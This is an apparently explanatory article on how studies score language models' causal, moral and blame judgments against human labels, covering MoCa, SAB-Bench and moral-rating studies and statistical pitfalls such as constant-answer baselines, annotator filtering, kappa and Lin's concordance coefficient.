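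These scores are also less precise than the paper's margins of error imply. The paper gives GPT-4 margins of 5.9 points on the causal stories and 8.9 on the moral ones, while the usual formula for 144 and 62 independent stories gives 8.1 and 12.3. The paper's margins are close to those for twice as many stories. Some scores also correspond to half a story, such as 41.3%, which is 59.5 out of 144. Each story was therefore probably counted twice, perhaps under two prompts, but this doesn't double the independent evidence. With the wider margin, GPT-4's causal agreement could be from 35% to 51%.

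### A program that ignores the story

A program that always printed "Ambiguous" would match 29 of the 62 moral labels (46.8%), more than GPT-4 did. On the causal stories, it would match 31.9%, and a program that always printed "No" would match 34.7%.

Some real models behaved much like this. In the longer list of results published online with the dataset, Falcon-40B-Instruct, MPT-7B-Chat and Llama 2 70B Chat each scored exactly 46.8% on the moral stories, with AUCs of 0.50 or 0.51. Falcon also scored 31.9% on the causal stories, with an AUC of 0.49. Its agreement was 11 points below GPT-4's on one set and 5 points above on the other, although it showed no ability to tell "Yes" stories from "No" stories on either.

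The mean gap rewards the same behaviour. Falcon's gap was 0.20 on the causal stories, less than half of GPT-4's, and 0.16 on the moral ones, about half of GPT-4's. If the consensus level on a story is m, a model that gives the majority answer with certainty has a gap of 1 − m, and a model that always assigns 50% has a gap of m − 0.5. The second gap is smaller whenever m is below 0.75. If Falcon's probabilities were always 50%, its gaps imply average consensus levels of about 0.70 on the causal stories and 0.66 on the moral ones. A model that always gave the majority answer with certainty would then have gaps of 0.30 and 0.34, which are larger than those of a model that ignores the story and always assigns 50%.

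Under the three-way score, a model that never answers "ambiguous" can agree with people on at most 98 of the 144 causal stories (68%) and 33 of the 62 moral ones (53%). The 68% limit helps interpret Gemini 2.0 Flash's 45% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, since that benchmark reused nearly all of the causal stories and the model missed almost every ambiguous one.

The AUC is the only one of the four scores on which a constant answer always looks uninformative. But it leaves out the ambiguous stories, and because the moral set has only ten "No" stories, GPT-4's AUC of 0.74 has a margin of error of about 0.17. Researchers who report agreement or the gap can also report the score of the best constant answer, so that readers can see whether the model does better.

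### How much can 25 answers settle?

The labels contain sampling error too. If half of a large population would say yes to a story, the number of yes answers in a sample of 25 follows a binomial distribution. The chance of 9 or fewer is 11.5%, as is the chance of 16 or more, so an evenly split story gets a "Yes" or "No" label about 23% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other population shares.

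| True share of yes | Chance of "Yes" | Chance of "Ambiguous" | Chance of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 77% | 11% |
| 60% | 42% | 56% | 1% |
| 70% | 81% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

A model given the true share for every story would still fail to match some labels. On average, it would match the labels of 77% of stories with a true share of 50% and 81% of those with a true share of 70%. For stories at the 60% cutoff, it could match little more than half.

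With 100 answers per story, the error rate would fall to about 4% for an even split and 2% for a true share of 70%. Stories near the 60% cutoff would stay uncertain however many people answered, as with any sharp cutoff. The mean gap has no cutoff, so sampling error affects it more gradually. The standard error of a share near one half is 10 percentage points with 25 answers and 5 with 100.

A model with perfect knowledge would average 78% on the four kinds of story in the table, so sampling error does not explain why GPT-4 matched only 43% of the causal labels. But sampling error is another reason to disregard differences of a few points between models.

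### Which details move the answer

None of these scores shows which details in a story led the model to its answer. Nie and colleagues therefore labelled the stories with factors that earlier experiments had linked to people's judgments. Each factor has opposing attributes. In the computer story, for example, Jane's login is abnormal rather than normal, and the norm she breaks is prescriptive (a rule about what should happen) rather than statistical (a pattern in what usually happens). In the cinderblock story, killing the teenager is a means of saving the crowd rather than a side effect. The killing takes personal force, and the teenager's death is inevitable because the explosion would have killed him anyway.

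The researchers then calculated the average marginal component effect, a measure from survey experiments that vary several attributes at once. Let A be the stories with one attribute, B the stories with the opposite attribute, and pₖ the share of yes answers to story k. In simplified form, the effect is

Δ = (mean of pₖ over A) − (mean of pₖ over B).

If people answer yes to 75% of questions about abnormal events and 50% of questions about normal ones, the effect of abnormality is +25 percentage points, which is about the size of the human effect in MoCa. The calculation for a model is the same, except that it uses the model's probability of answering yes instead of the share of people who did.

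The invented example below shows what the measure adds. In it, a person either breaks or follows a rule, and either acts or fails to act. Each entry is the percentage of yes answers when asked whether that person caused the outcome.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule by acting | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Breaks the rule by not acting | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Follows the rule by acting | 40 | 70 | 25 |
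| Follows the rule by not acting | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Mean gap from people | | 15 | 15 |
| Effect of breaking the rule | +40 | +10 | +40 |
| Effect of acting | +10 | +40 | +10 |

Both models have a mean gap of 15 points. Model B answers yes too rarely, but its answers change with both details exactly as people's do. Model A has the right average, but its answers change mostly with the wrong detail.

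In MoCa, the chat models Claude v1 and GPT-3.5-turbo had similar causal agreement, at 36.1% and 35.4%. But Claude v1, like people, said yes more often when the story involved a prescriptive norm, while GPT-3.5-turbo leaned strongly towards statistical norms. The table lists some other differences Nie and colleagues found.

| Factor | People's tendency | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal or normal event | Abnormal events are causes more often | text-davinci-003 showed this more strongly than people; several small models did not show it |
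| Personal force | Harm by personal force is less permissible | Only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 matched |
| Means or side effect | Harm as a side effect is more permissible | No model had a clear preference |
| Who benefits | More permissible if the agent also benefits | Claude v1 leaned the same way; GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 leaned the other way |

A model might respond differently from people because it misread the story. To check this, the researchers took ten mismatched answers from each of four models on each task and asked the models to explain them. The small model text-curie-001 misstated the facts in 8 of 10 causal stories and 3 of 10 moral ones, while GPT-4 misstated them in none. The models gave these explanations after answering, and the explanations may not reflect how they reached their answers. Still, misreading is unlikely to explain most of GPT-4's mismatches.

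A model can also recognise a factor without giving it the weight people do. When the researchers picked out the relevant passage and named the factor, text-davinci-002 chose the right attribute 85.5% of the time on causal stories, compared with 68.2% for always choosing the most common one. It distinguished prescriptive norms from statistical ones 97% of the time, but its agreement with people on causal judgments was only 37.8%.

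### What the factor effects can support

The difference between two averages measures the effect of an attribute only if the two groups of stories are otherwise alike. Survey researchers usually ensure this by combining attributes at random. MoCa's stories come from experiments with different plots, and nobody assigned their attributes at random across the whole set. If most of the stories about statistical norms involved machines and most of the stories about prescriptive norms involved people, a model that was less likely to call a machine a cause would appear to respond to the type of norm.

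Nie and colleagues argue that drawing stories from many papers should make the attributes close to random, but they acknowledge that their selection may have biased the estimates. Searching for pairs with a clear difference adds another bias, because it favours stories in which the varied detail had a large effect on people, without considering the models' answers. Some models may look less sensitive than people partly for this reason.

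The estimates are also quite uncertain. For each effect, the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the data, and they treated the effect as inconclusive if the interval included zero. In GPT-4's answers, for instance, acting against the source of a threat, such as a hijacked plane, seemed more permissible than redirecting the threat towards other people, but the interval included zero. Even when a model's interval includes zero and people's does not, the two effects may not differ significantly. Showing that they do requires testing the difference directly.

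A dataset can avoid the first problem by varying the factors within each plot. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) starts from a simple causal graph of what leads to what in a dilemma. A language model fills in the variables of a template built on the graph, and a program combines the pieces into test items that differ in controlled ways. Changing these factors affected the moral judgments of both the human participants and the two language models tested.

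### Personas and a search for better prompts

One reply from a model cannot reproduce the variety in 25 people's answers. Nie and colleagues tried to add variety by putting a persona before the question, such as "Jane Smith is a liberal activist." They tested 25 personas, five from each of five simulated online communities, on the two text-davinci models. They also searched automatically for a prompt that would bring the answers closer to people's. The table shows the main results for text-davinci-003 on the causal stories and text-davinci-002 on the moral ones. "Best" and "worst" refer to agreement with people.

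| | Causal agreement | Causal gap | Moral agreement | Moral gap | Moral AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 41.3 | 0.41 | 32.3 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Average over personas | 39.7 | 0.31 | 28.9 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Best persona | 42.7 | 0.31 | 37.1 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Worst persona | 37.2 | 0.29 | 18.5 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Prompt search | 40.6 | 0.41 | 40.4 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The choice of persona changed agreement by up to 18.6 points on the moral stories and 5.5 points on the causal stories. The contrast is smaller in numbers of stories, at about 12 of the 62 moral stories and 8 of the 144 causal ones. Picking the best and worst of 25 personas on so few stories also exaggerates the difference between them. The best persona on the moral stories was "Allen Lee is a really cool guy" and the worst was "Paul Brown is an anti-vaccine activist". Even the best scored well below the 46.8% that always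 answering "Ambiguous" would get.

Averaging over personas reduced the causal gap from 0.41 to 0.31, while three-way agreement fell slightly. The persona with the lowest causal agreement had the smallest gap. Averaging can shrink the gap even if the personas don't represent different kinds of people. If 60% of people say yes, a persona that always says yes has a gap of 0.4 and one that always says no has a gap of 0.6, but their average is 0.5, which has a gap of only 0.1. Averaging over personas that answered at random would also shrink the gap.

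The drop from 0.41 to 0.31 may not be real. In the paper's appendix, the two text-davinci models have almost identical scores with personas, including the same best and worst moral agreement, although their moral gaps without personas were 0.30 and 0.51. Either the personas removed nearly all of the difference between the models, or one model's results appear under both names. In the second case, the two figures could come from different models, since text-davinci-002 had a causal gap of 0.31 without a persona.

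For the prompt search, the researchers gave a model five stories with answers attributed to a man called James and had it complete "James is a ...". They generated 200 descriptions, ranked them by how probable each made the five answers, and tested the best one on the other stories. On the causal stories, descriptions such as "very smart person" did not improve text-davinci-003's agreement. On the moral stories, "James is a consequentialist" (someone who judges acts by their results) raised text-davinci-002's agreement by 8.1 points.

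The same prompt lowered the AUC from 0.67 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Unlike the AUC, agreement includes the 29 ambiguous stories, so a prompt can raise agreement by moving probabilities into or out of the 40–60% band even if the model then ranks the clear stories less accurately. Nie and colleagues caution that the result does not mean that people are consequentialists. In one story, set in the Second World War, participants overwhelmingly rejected killing five children in an orphanage to save hundreds of others.

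## A blame and responsibility benchmark labelled by two experts

MoCa's stories had different plots, which made it hard to tell which detail had changed an answer. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) built SAB-Bench, a benchmark that partly consists of stories with the same plot but different details. Two psychologists labelled it instead of an online panel, and it has four possible answers (no, low, medium and high) instead of yes and no.

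In one story, a general has a platoon leader and a soldier carry out an artillery strike during an exercise. The general lets the platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings, A and B. The platoon leader and the soldier know that workers are cleaning inside A, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader orders a strike on A, which injures the workers. The story comes with two questions about each of the three people, one on how responsible they are and one on how much they are to blame.

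Keeping these questions separate avoids some of the ambiguity Malle found in the word "responsible". In the theories behind the benchmark, responsibility is accountability for the outcome, while blame also depends on justifications and excuses. The soldier might be accountable for the injuries but deserve less blame because he was following an order.

The benchmark has 472 controlled stories in each language, Chinese and English, built from 11 templates. In 320 "general" stories, nobody has a duty to answer for anyone else's conduct. In 80 "vicarious" stories, one person supervises another, as a parent does a child. The other 72 involve a chain of command. The researchers describe each person by five factors: whether the person acted deliberately, was free to choose, could foresee the harm, could prevent it and had a duty to prevent it. The relation between the people always fixes freedom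 and duty, and sometimes a third factor. The templates vary the rest, which always include foreknowledge. "Intention" here covers only the action, so the platoon leader intends the strike on A whether or not he wants to hurt the workers.

Another 864 stories come from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. A language model rewrote the posts as short neutral narratives, and the questions are about one person in each. There are 8,800 questions in total across both languages and both kinds of question.

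### How well the experts agreed

The two social psychologists were fluent in both languages and did not know each other. They received written definitions of the labels, practised on a pilot set and then worked alone, without seeing how the researchers had set the factors. They chose the same label for 86.8% of the questions.

Two people who picked labels at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

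κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

*Measuring agreement among several raters* describes kappa as the agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed. Chance agreement is how often the experts would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they really did. On the English responsibility questions, the experts agreed on 1,946 of 2,200, or 88.5%. "High" was a common label, so chance agreement was about 31%, and kappa is (0.885 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.83. Kappa averaged 0.826 over both languages and both kinds of question. A version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily was about 0.94, so most of the disagreements were probably between neighbouring labels.

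Kappa shows that the two experts were consistent with each other. This may be partly because they worked from written definitions. "Medium" responsibility, for example, meant a substantial contribution limited by something like a lack of knowledge or control. For blame, the experts were also told to consider whether the person had acted intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily. Two psychologists given different instructions might agree with each other just as often but choose different labels.

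Yu and colleagues then dropped every question on which the experts differed, which left 7,639.

### Exact labels and rank order

When the experts' label is "high", exact agreement counts "medium" as just as wrong as "no". The researchers therefore also calculated Spearman's rank correlation within each controlled story, which measures how closely the model's ranking of the people matches the experts' ranking. The invented answers below show how the two scores differ for the artillery story.

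| | Experts | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Low | No | High | Medium |
| Platoon leader | High | Medium | High | High |
| Soldier | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Exact agreement | | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Model A is always one step more lenient than the experts, so it gets every label wrong but keeps the order right. Model B's correlation is undefined because its answers don't vary. The published scores apparently count undefined correlations as zero, since a program that always gives the most common label averages exactly 0.

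Yu and colleagues tested 32 models with four prompts each. Nine of the models were commercial, mostly smaller, faster versions such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Averaged over all models and prompts, exact agreement was 43.1% for responsibility and 39.8% for blame, and the rank correlations were 0.35 and 0.40 respectively. GPT-5-mini had the highest exact agreement on responsibility, at 56.9%, and Grok-4.3 had the highest on blame, at 60.0%. The researchers also looked for the five factors in the hidden states of five small models.

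So models seem better at responsibility on exact agreement but better at blame on the other score. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing an exact level of blame takes finer judgment than ordering people by blame. But the frequency of the labels could also explain the difference in exact agreement. The experts' label is "High" for 42.7% of the responsibility questions, so a program that always output "High" would do about as well as the average model. For blame, the same program would score only 31.5%. After a rough correction for chance agreement, the models are no better at responsibility than at blame. If they used each label as often as the experts did, chance agreement would be 31% for responsibility and 26% for blame, and the average model's kappa would be about 0.17 for responsibility and 0.19 for blame.

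The table shows the percentage of exact agreement for each type of relationship between the people in the story. The scores for the most common label come from random test samples.

| | General | Vicarious | Chain of command | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility: GPT-5-mini | 55.9 | 51.9 | 46.2 | 61.9 |
| Responsibility: Grok-4.3 | 51.8 | 39.3 | 48.0 | 66.6 |
| Responsibility: commonest label | 34.9 | 60.2 | 34.5 | 51.2 |
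| Blame: GPT-5-mini | 44.7 | 66.6 | 44.7 | 49.4 |
| Blame: Grok-4.3 | 61.5 | 46.1 | 62.0 | 60.3 |
| Blame: commonest label | 26.0 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 44.1 |

All 32 models did worse on responsibility in the vicarious stories than a program that always gave the most common label. GPT-5-mini came closest, and it was also the best model on blame in the same stories.

The rank correlations are also lower outside the general stories. For responsibility, Grok-4.3 scored 0.67 in general stories, 0.23 in vicarious ones and 0.32 in chains of command. For blame, it scored 0.76, 0.48 and about 0.65. The vicarious figures need some caution because each story has only two people, so its correlation can only be 1, −1, or zero if the model ties them. About 60% of the responsibility labels in these stories are "High", so the experts probably often gave both people the same label. If those stories also count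 as zero, even a perfect model would average well below 1.

The models also received less information than the experts. Their prompts listed the four labels without defining them, so a model could interpret the artillery story as the experts did and still use a different threshold between "medium" and "high". One of the four prompts named the five factors, but average agreement with that prompt was only 41.9%, compared with 40.5% when the model simply answered. Nobody has yet reported how the models perform when the prompt includes the experts' definitions.

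### When intention or foreknowledge is absent

Yu and colleagues also split the questions by factor. The table gives exact agreement in percent.

| | Intention absent | Intention present | Foreknowledge absent | Foreknowledge present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility: GPT-5-mini | 42.0 | 62.8 | 47.3 | 65.8 |
| Responsibility: Grok-4.3 | 49.5 | 58.6 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
| Blame: GPT-5-mini | 33.1 | 54.3 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
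| Blame: Grok-4.3 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 59.1 | 60.9 |

GPT-5-mini agreed with the experts much less often about people who had not acted deliberately or could not have foreseen the harm. The table doesn't show whether the model judges accidents too harshly, because a wrong label may be too high or too low. Yu and colleagues warn that the groups can also differ in their mix of stories and in how often the experts used each label, so the gaps in agreement do not measure the effect of intention or foreknowledge.

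The controlled stories would allow a better test. Their templates vary what the person knew in advance while the plot stays the same, so a researcher could take pairs that differ only in this foreknowledge and compare the change in the model's label with the change in the experts' label.

### What the filter removes

Keeping only the questions on which the experts agreed gives each question the single label that exact scoring needs, without forcing the experts into a consensus they didn't have. When two people who have never met independently choose the same one of four labels, a model's different choice is also harder to attribute to one person's careless labelling.

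The 1,161 removed questions were unevenly spread across the types of story. Judging by the benchmark's counts, the experts disagreed on 37% of the questions about laboratory stories, 17% of those about Reddit stories and only 4% of those about all the other controlled stories. In one laboratory story, a student's carelessness leaves a classmate scalded by molten metal. Yu and colleagues checked that the mix of relations and factors had barely changed, but those comparisons pool different plots and so don't show the loss of laboratory questions. They acknowledge that the filter may favour clearer cases.

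Removing the questions on which the experts disagreed has a limited effect on the models' scores. GPT-5-mini scored 56.9% on the 88% of responsibility questions that remained. On a removed question, a model can match at most one of the two experts, so its average score there cannot exceed 50%. With those questions included, GPT-5-mini would have scored between 50% and 56%. The true figure may be toward the lower end, because Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* that algorithms that predict how individual people will rate a text did better on people who tend to agree with others.

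The filter does more damage to the human comparison. On the full set, the two experts agreed 86.8% of the time, which gives some idea of what a good score would be. On the filtered set, they agree 100% of the time because the filter keeps only the cases they agreed on. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* makes the general point that agreement figures from a filtered subset describe that subset and do not correct the figure for the original task.

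Agreement between two people is also weak evidence that a larger group would agree. If a share p of a population would choose the more popular of two labels, the probability that two randomly chosen people agree, so that the question is kept, is p² + (1 − p)², as in the BIG-bench calculation. In a fraction (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²] of the kept questions, both people chose the less popular label.

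| Split in the population | Chance that the question survives | Chance that a surviving label is the less popular one |
|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 82% | 1% |
| 70–30 | 58% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 52% | 31% |

A filter that requires two people to agree therefore keeps more than half of the questions on which a population is split 60–40, and labels nearly a third of those with the minority's answer. The experts' high agreement suggests that trained psychologists are rarely this divided over the plots, but it doesn't show how divided the public is.

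Earlier experiments on similar stories found more disagreement. The benchmark's office templates draw on Mao and Gratch's *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (2012). Mao and Gratch asked 30 people about a version of the story of the executive and the environment in which the chairman orders a vice president to start the harmful programme, and she does. Twenty-two people said he had coerced her, and eight said he had not. In a second experiment, 27 people read about a firing squad in which only one marksman had live bullets. Nineteen blamed all the marksmen, three blamed only the one with live bullets, and five blamed nobody. Two people picked at random from that group would agree about 52% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from SAB-Bench, because the participants were students and staff at one university and chose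 from different answers than the SAB-Bench experts did.

Two experts represent two cultures even less well, particularly in the vicarious stories. In *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, Zemba, Young and Morris (2006) told students in Japan and the United States about a pupil who got food poisoning because a school cook had left eggs out of the refrigerator. In one version, the current principal had joined the school after the incident. On a scale from 1 to 4, the American students rated this principal's responsibility at 1.29 on average, and the Japanese students rated it at 2.16. Both groups rated the cook's responsibility at about 3.9. A single label for the principal would misrepresent at least one of the groups.

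SAB-Bench has Chinese and English versions of every story, but the same two bilingual psychologists labelled both, so comparing the labels cannot show how Chinese and English speakers differ. A difference between the versions might reflect how the language of a story affected these two psychologists, or how translation changed the story.

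## Moral ratings that correlate closely but differ in level

SAB-Bench's experts chose among four labels. Psychologists more often ask for a number, such as a rating from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and average the ratings for each scenario. A researcher can then correlate those averages with a model's ratings. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, reported a correlation of 0.95. Both critics and supporters of simulated participants have cited this result.

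The researchers took 464 scenarios, with their human ratings, from five published papers. The acts ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. They tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that MoCa also covers, and first gave it examples from a set of 16 other scenarios. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, a forum post reviewing such studies, each prompt contained an instruction, four of these examples picked at random, and the new scenario. The researchers also checked for memorised scenarios. In the one dataset they broke down by gender and age, the correlation stayed above 0.93 in every group.

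Dillion and colleagues called this result "just one anecdote" and made no strong claim about how human-like models' judgments are. They suggested that moral scenarios may be unusually easy for models, because people's ratings depend heavily on features plain in the text, such as an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim. They expected models to help pilot questions and check results, but probably never to replace participants fully. They also reported that GPT-3.5, unlike people, did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and that it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

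### Gaps on 52 of 60 situations

The preregistered study *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments* (Grizzard and colleagues, 2025) compared average ratings from 940 people with those from text-davinci-003 and the newer GPT-4o on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were again nearly perfect. But the models' ratings differed clearly from people's on 52 of the 60 situations, according to *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), a summary from the lead researcher's university, Ohio State. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did.

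The models also used few distinct scores. Across the 60 situations, one gave only 9 different ratings and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because averages over many people would seldom coincide exactly even if each person picked from a short list. Still, a model that uses 9 scores for 60 situations gives each score to nearly seven situations on average, including some that people judge quite differently.

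### How both results can be true

Suppose people and a model rate five acts from 1 (very wrong) to 7 (very good), with 4 as the neutral point.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Act 4 | Act 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Model | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Difference | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The correlation is exactly 1 because the gap between the model's ratings of any two acts is half the gap between people's ratings of them. But the model's ratings are 2 points higher on average, and it gives approving ratings to two acts that people rate as wrong.

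Lin's concordance coefficient, which Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, lowers the score for such differences. For two sets of ratings x and y, with means x̄ and ȳ, variances sₓ² and sᵧ², and covariance sₓᵧ, it is

ρ_c = 2sₓᵧ / [sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²].

In the example, the variances are 2 and 0.5, the covariance is 1 and the means differ by 2, so the coefficient is 2 / (2 + 0.5 + 4), or about 0.31. (This uses variances and a covariance calculated by dividing by the number of acts. Dividing by one less, as some programs do, gives 0.35.) Hutson and Yu (2021), in *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient*, explain that the coefficient is the ordinary correlation multiplied by an accuracy term, which equals 1 only if both sets have the same mean and the same spread. Here, the shift in the mean lowers the coefficient more than the difference in spread does. If the model's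 ratings were 2 points too high but had the right spread, the coefficient would be 0.50, and if they had half the spread but the right mean, it would be 0.80.

### Thirty scenarios with a correlation of 0.99

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini for 30 of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues used, lightly reworded into a common format. About 190 people rated each scenario from −4 to 4. The model's prompt included rated examples, as in the earlier study.

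The correlation was 0.99, but GPT-4o-mini's rating was further from zero than people's on 29 of the 30 scenarios. The average gap was 0.89 points. For instance, people rated breaking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information at −2.30, while the model rated it at −3.94.

Lin's coefficient for these 30 pairs of averages is 0.96, which barely reflects the difference in level. Its denominator includes the variance of the ratings, which is large here because the scenarios are 16 clearly good acts and 14 clearly bad ones, with nothing in between. The gap of 0.89 points is small next to the nearly 6 points between people's average ratings of the good and bad acts. The same gap would lower the coefficient much more if all the acts were mildly bad.

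The same spread also raises the ordinary correlation. A program that gave one fixed score to every good act and a lower one to every bad act would also have a correlation of 0.99 with people's averages. Calculating the correlation separately within each group tests whether a model can do more than sort acts into good and bad. For GPT-4o-mini, it is 0.56 among the bad acts and −0.09 among the good ones. With only 16 good acts, the second figure has a 95% interval from about −0.56 to 0.42, so the model may have some ability to rank them, but the overall correlation of 0.99 is no evidence that it does. Scenarios closer to neutral would be a harder test. The larger sets contain milder acts than these 30, so the figures for the two groups may not apply to them.

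### Errors that cancel out

Three years after the first paper, part of the same team tested newer models in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They collected ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 people, a sample that matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. Correlations with the human averages ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. The models ranked differently on mean squared error, the average squared gap between the model's ratings and the human averages, which was 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B, 1.00 for GPT-5, 1.37 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.92 for GPT-3.5. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but Qwen's ratings were closer to people's.

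The researchers also tested whether each model's ratings were too high or too low on average. They found no significant bias for GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini or Qwen, and suggested that newer models may have less of the systematic error that Grizzard and colleagues found.

A paired test can miss the error when a model rates good acts too high and bad acts too low, because the differences cancel in the average. In Schröder and colleagues' 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini rated the good acts 0.69 points too high and the bad ones 1.11 points too low, so the average difference was only −0.15. A paired test on those differences is far from significant (t is about −0.8), but testing the good and bad acts separately would reveal the pattern. GPT-5's average difference was also close to zero, yet its squared error of 1.00 means that its ratings were typically about a point from people's.

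Dillion, Liu and colleagues point out that two groups of people also differ in their average ratings. When they repeatedly split their participants in half, the two halves' averages for a scenario differed by 0.23 points on average. With enough participants, a gap of this size can be statistically significant without mattering in practice, so a count like 52 out of 60 should be reported with the size of the gaps. The gaps for GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini are several times larger than 0.23.

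### When rescaling is a fair repair

One response to a difference in level is to convert the model's ratings to the human scale. In the invented example, doubling each of the model's ratings and subtracting 8 reproduces people's ratings exactly. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value*, a guide to numerical data, compares this to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which correlate perfectly and describe the same weather although the numbers differ.

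Readings from one thermometer can be converted to another's scale because both measure the same quantity and one conversion holds at every temperature. A researcher who converts a model's moral ratings to the human scale has to show that something similar is true. The conversion should come from one set of scenarios and then work on others, including scenarios of a different kind. Relying on the model's ratings is also easier to defend if the study needs only the order of the scenarios or the relative size of the differences between them. For example, a psychologist picking the 20 worst acts from a list of 400 doesn't need the model to use −4 as rarely as people do.

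Rescaling is harder to justify when the points on the scale have labels. In the example, people rated the first act 2, on the wrong side of neutral, and the model rated it 5, on the good side. Rescaling turns the model's favorable rating into an unfavorable one. That might be right if the model used the labels differently, but a model that judged the act more leniently would produce the same numbers. Scenarios with an obvious answer could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model also gave a plainly terrible act a 5, a different use of the scale would be the more likely explanation.

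A good fit after rescaling can also hide a failure to tell similar acts apart. For the 30 scenarios, the best straight-line conversion multiplies GPT-4o-mini's ratings by 0.76 and adds 0.19, which reduces the root mean squared error from 1.00 to 0.39 points. But the program with just two scores, one for good acts and one for bad, has an error of 0.37 when its scores are also chosen to minimize the error. Rescaling made the model's ratings less extreme but did not improve its ranking of the good acts. A straight-line conversion also cannot separate situations to which a model gave identical scores, which happened often in Grizzard and colleagues' study.

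The conversion also requires human ratings. *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), a reply to Dillion and colleagues' original paper, argues that human subjects are indispensable. In Schröder and colleagues' summary of the argument, researchers would have to check a simulation against human data even if it were nearly always right, so they could simply use the human data. This is most persuasive for a single small study. If 50 human-rated scenarios were enough to establish a conversion that held for another 400, the model would still save a lot of work.

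### The motives of a whistleblower

Some disagreements remain after any reasonable rescaling. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found one by asking about a person's motives as well as their character. In their story, Dr Bauer finds out that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, has billed a health insurer for treatments that never took place. Depending on the version, Bauer either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

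The human answers came from two samples in an earlier study by Brotzeller and colleagues. In one, 125 people read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team. In the other, 742 people read that they had heard about it some time later. Each person saw one version of Bauer's decision and rated, from 1 to 6, 12 statements about motives and 16 character traits, such as "honest" and "loyal". The motives were doing one's duty, helping others, benefiting oneself and harming others. Wu and Dreher gave the same materials to five models and ran each model 200 times on every version of the story.

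The models' average character ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 for the smaller sample and 0.75 to 0.94 for the larger one. Each correlation is based on only four pairs of averages, one for each version of Bauer's decision. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so one in 20 would be 0.90 or higher. The correlation can also be high when a model misses a difference found in people's ratings. People in the smaller sample rated Bauer's character 2.70 for staying silent and 3.38 for going to the newspaper. Llama-3.1-8B gave 4.09 and 4.08, but its correlation was still 0.92.

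The table shows how much the average ratings changed between silence and any kind of reporting, using the materials for the smaller sample.

| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +2.61 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +3.93 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +3.52 | +0.65 |
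| Benefiting oneself | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −3.07 | −0.31 |
| Harming others | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.26 |

People and models both rated someone who reports fraud as having a better character and a stronger sense of duty than someone who stays silent. Every model also rated the person who reports as having a greater wish to help others, but people did not. The 95% interval for the change in people's ratings of this motive runs from −0.50 to +0.48, and the changes for all five models fall outside it. The result was similar in the larger sample, where people's ratings changed by about −0.08 and the models' ratings by roughly +1.5 to +3.4.

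The human average of −0.01 combines different reactions to three kinds of reporting. Compared with silence, people in the smaller sample rated the wish to help slightly higher when Bauer told the compliance department or the authorities, and 0.44 points lower when Bauer told the newspaper. Llama-3.1-8B also rated it lower when Bauer told the newspaper. The other four models rated it much higher for all three kinds of reporting.

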